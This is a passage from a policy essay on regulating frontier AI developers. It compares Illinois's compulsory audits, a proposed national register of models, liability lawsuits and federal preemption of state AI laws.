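The Illinois audit is compulsory, but it mainly checks whether a developer meets the Act's requirements, including following its own safety framework, so a developer with an unambitious framework could pass easily. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it stood before final passage, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish the report with sensitive details removed. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million in about an hour and a quarter.

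All four states assume that somebody can do the checking well, but licensing a verifier does not ensure that a suitable test exists. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

### A register of frontier models

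Governments could learn more about frontier models without first deciding who should check them. In 2023 Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of these models, and Hadfield developed the idea in her February 2026 paper. She compares it to the registers of land, companies and cars that governments rely on to collect taxes and enforce laws.

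Under Hadfield's proposal, a developer would have to register a frontier model before offering it in the country. The developer would tell the government how much computing power and data it had used, where the data came from, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The model wouldn't have to pass any test, and the government would keep the information confidential.

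Businesses that buy access to a model would have to check that it was registered, just as an employer checks that a new worker has the right to work. Foreign developers would then have a reason to register too. The government could also stop sales quickly by suspending a registration, for example if one developer reported a dangerous ability that others hadn't yet looked for in their own models.

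The register would give officials information that developers have but have not shared. Officials could also compare reports from all developers, which might reveal a little that no single developer knows. The register would help much less with identifying dangers that nobody has discovered, or with estimating what a model is worth to its users. It would also miss any model that a developer uses only internally, since nobody buys it.

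Collecting reports requires less competence than judging models, and an honest mistake in a file does little harm. Suspending a registration is riskier, because an official who can make every customer stop using a model has almost the same power as one who issues licences, and the evidence behind the decision would be confidential. A legislature that expected officials to be self-interested would put time limits and court review on suspensions, as the FRONTIER Act does for emergency orders, or leave that power out at first. The checks on buyers could also push some businesses towards free models that they can download and run without telling anyone.

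Hadfield also wants a public register of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, so that people can find out whom to sue if an agent cheats them. The register would be most useful to people who think courts should do much of the regulating.

### Lawsuits instead of a special regulator

Zephyr Teachout, an American law professor, wants AI companies to face more ordinary law rather than get their own regulator. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she criticizes them for asking for a special agency, immunity from antitrust law and an end to state AI laws. She thinks they expect a new regulatory system to be much easier to control than the old ones.

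Teachout argues that product liability already deters dangerous products because investors won't fund a product likely to lose in court. Lawsuits helped make cars safer and forced drug companies to reveal risks that regulators had missed. She accepts that expert agencies can help, but only if state attorneys general and private citizens can enforce the law too. States and citizens could then still take a company to court even if it had captured the federal government.

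Spreading enforcement across several bodies makes lax enforcement less likely, but it also makes unjustified cases more likely. Suppose ten enforcers can each bring a case, and the industry has an 80% chance of capturing any one of them. If the chances are independent, it captures all ten only about 11% of the time. But if each enforcer also has an independent 10% chance of bringing an unjustified case, perhaps because an attorney general is running for governor, the developer has a 65% chance of facing at least one.

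The American tobacco cases illustrate both effects. State attorneys general began suing cigarette companies in 1994, when federal regulators had done little, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. But the states' income from the settlement then depended on the companies' sales. The settlement also encouraged states to require cigarette makers outside it to set money aside for future claims, which helped protect the established companies from cheaper rivals. This protection fits Stigler's theory that regulation tends to benefit the regulated industry, even though the companies had fought the lawsuits.

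Ball thinks liability is a poor way to govern misuse of frontier models. Telephone companies are not liable for fraudsters' calls, and he expects AI to become as basic to the economy as telephones. He also expects lawyers to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an agent released by a Chinese start-up, used Anthropic's model. If it had caused harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, whoever was at fault. Lawsuits are also wasteful, since only about half of what defendants pay reaches the victims.

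The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks, because a telephone company can't tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, whereas a developer can train its model to refuse some requests and watch for patterns of abuse. Ball himself says that developers can often prevent misuse more efficiently than the police can respond to it. He and Teachout mainly disagree about who should decide how much prevention is enough. She trusts judges and juries to decide case by case, while he fears that people with no expertise would set the first standards for the whole industry, and that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months.

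Courts depend less on benevolence than an agency does, because an injured person and a lawyer who takes a share of the damages both have selfish reasons to pursue a case. Courts can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which the UK AI Security Institute can't. But they usually act after the harm, and no judge can make a bankrupt developer pay the full cost of a catastrophe.

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, proposed a partial remedy in 2024. When a developer's carelessness causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. Suppose the same kind of carelessness leads to one disaster costing $1 trillion for every thousand accidents costing $10 million each. A court could add $1 billion to the damages for each accident, which a large developer could afford. But juries would have to estimate how many accidents occur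 for every disaster, and even specialist agencies find it hard to judge such rare dangers. Some disasters may also come without any accidents first.

### One national law or many state laws

Teachout's approach depends on states being free to act, and the Trump administration has been trying to restrict them. Its December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list those it considered burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws and called for a bill in Congress to override many of them. Only a valid federal law can override state laws in this way, which is called preemption, so the order worked mainly as a threat. It didn't stop Virginia, Illinois and California from signing their laws on verifiers in 2026.

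Supporters of preemption worry about the cost of following many different laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. Suppose 20 states each pass a law that costs a developer $3 million a year. The combined $60 million is 0.3% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $600 million. A patchwork can therefore protect the largest developers from smaller competitors, just as a complicated licence would.

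So far, though, the states have largely copied each other. The Illinois text uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53, and it lets state officials recognise equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents. If complying with each additional state's rules costs only $300,000 because the paperwork is nearly the same, the smaller company's total compliance cost falls from $60 million to $8.7 million, or about 1.5% of its revenue.

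Buchanan's work gives some support to both state and national regulation of AI. In *The Power to Tax* (1980), he and Brennan argued that governments exploit people less when they have to compete for residents and businesses. A state that overtaxes its factories will lose them. But a developer can't escape Illinois's AI law by leaving Illinois, because the law can still apply if it sells there. Illinois can also impose costs on developers and customers in other states, who can't vote in its elections. Competition between states therefore restrains AI laws less than it restrains taxes, which is a good reason for a national rule.

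The best argument against preemption is that nobody yet knows which rule should be national. Illinois is about to try compulsory audits and California voluntary ones, so Congress could compare the results before choosing. State laws are also a backup if the federal agency fails. Overriding them before Congress has passed a substitute would leave developers with fewer rules. Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states go further, as Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would, though developers would still face some differences between states.

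Private verifiers might reduce those differences without preemption. Ball designed his private bodies to work across state lines, so that one audit could satisfy every state that accepted the same certificate. States would have to agree on which verifiers to trust, and a lenient state might approve one that the others wouldn't. Connecticut's pilot could provide some early evidence, because the University of Connecticut institute evaluating it will also advise on whether the state should recognise other states' verifiers.
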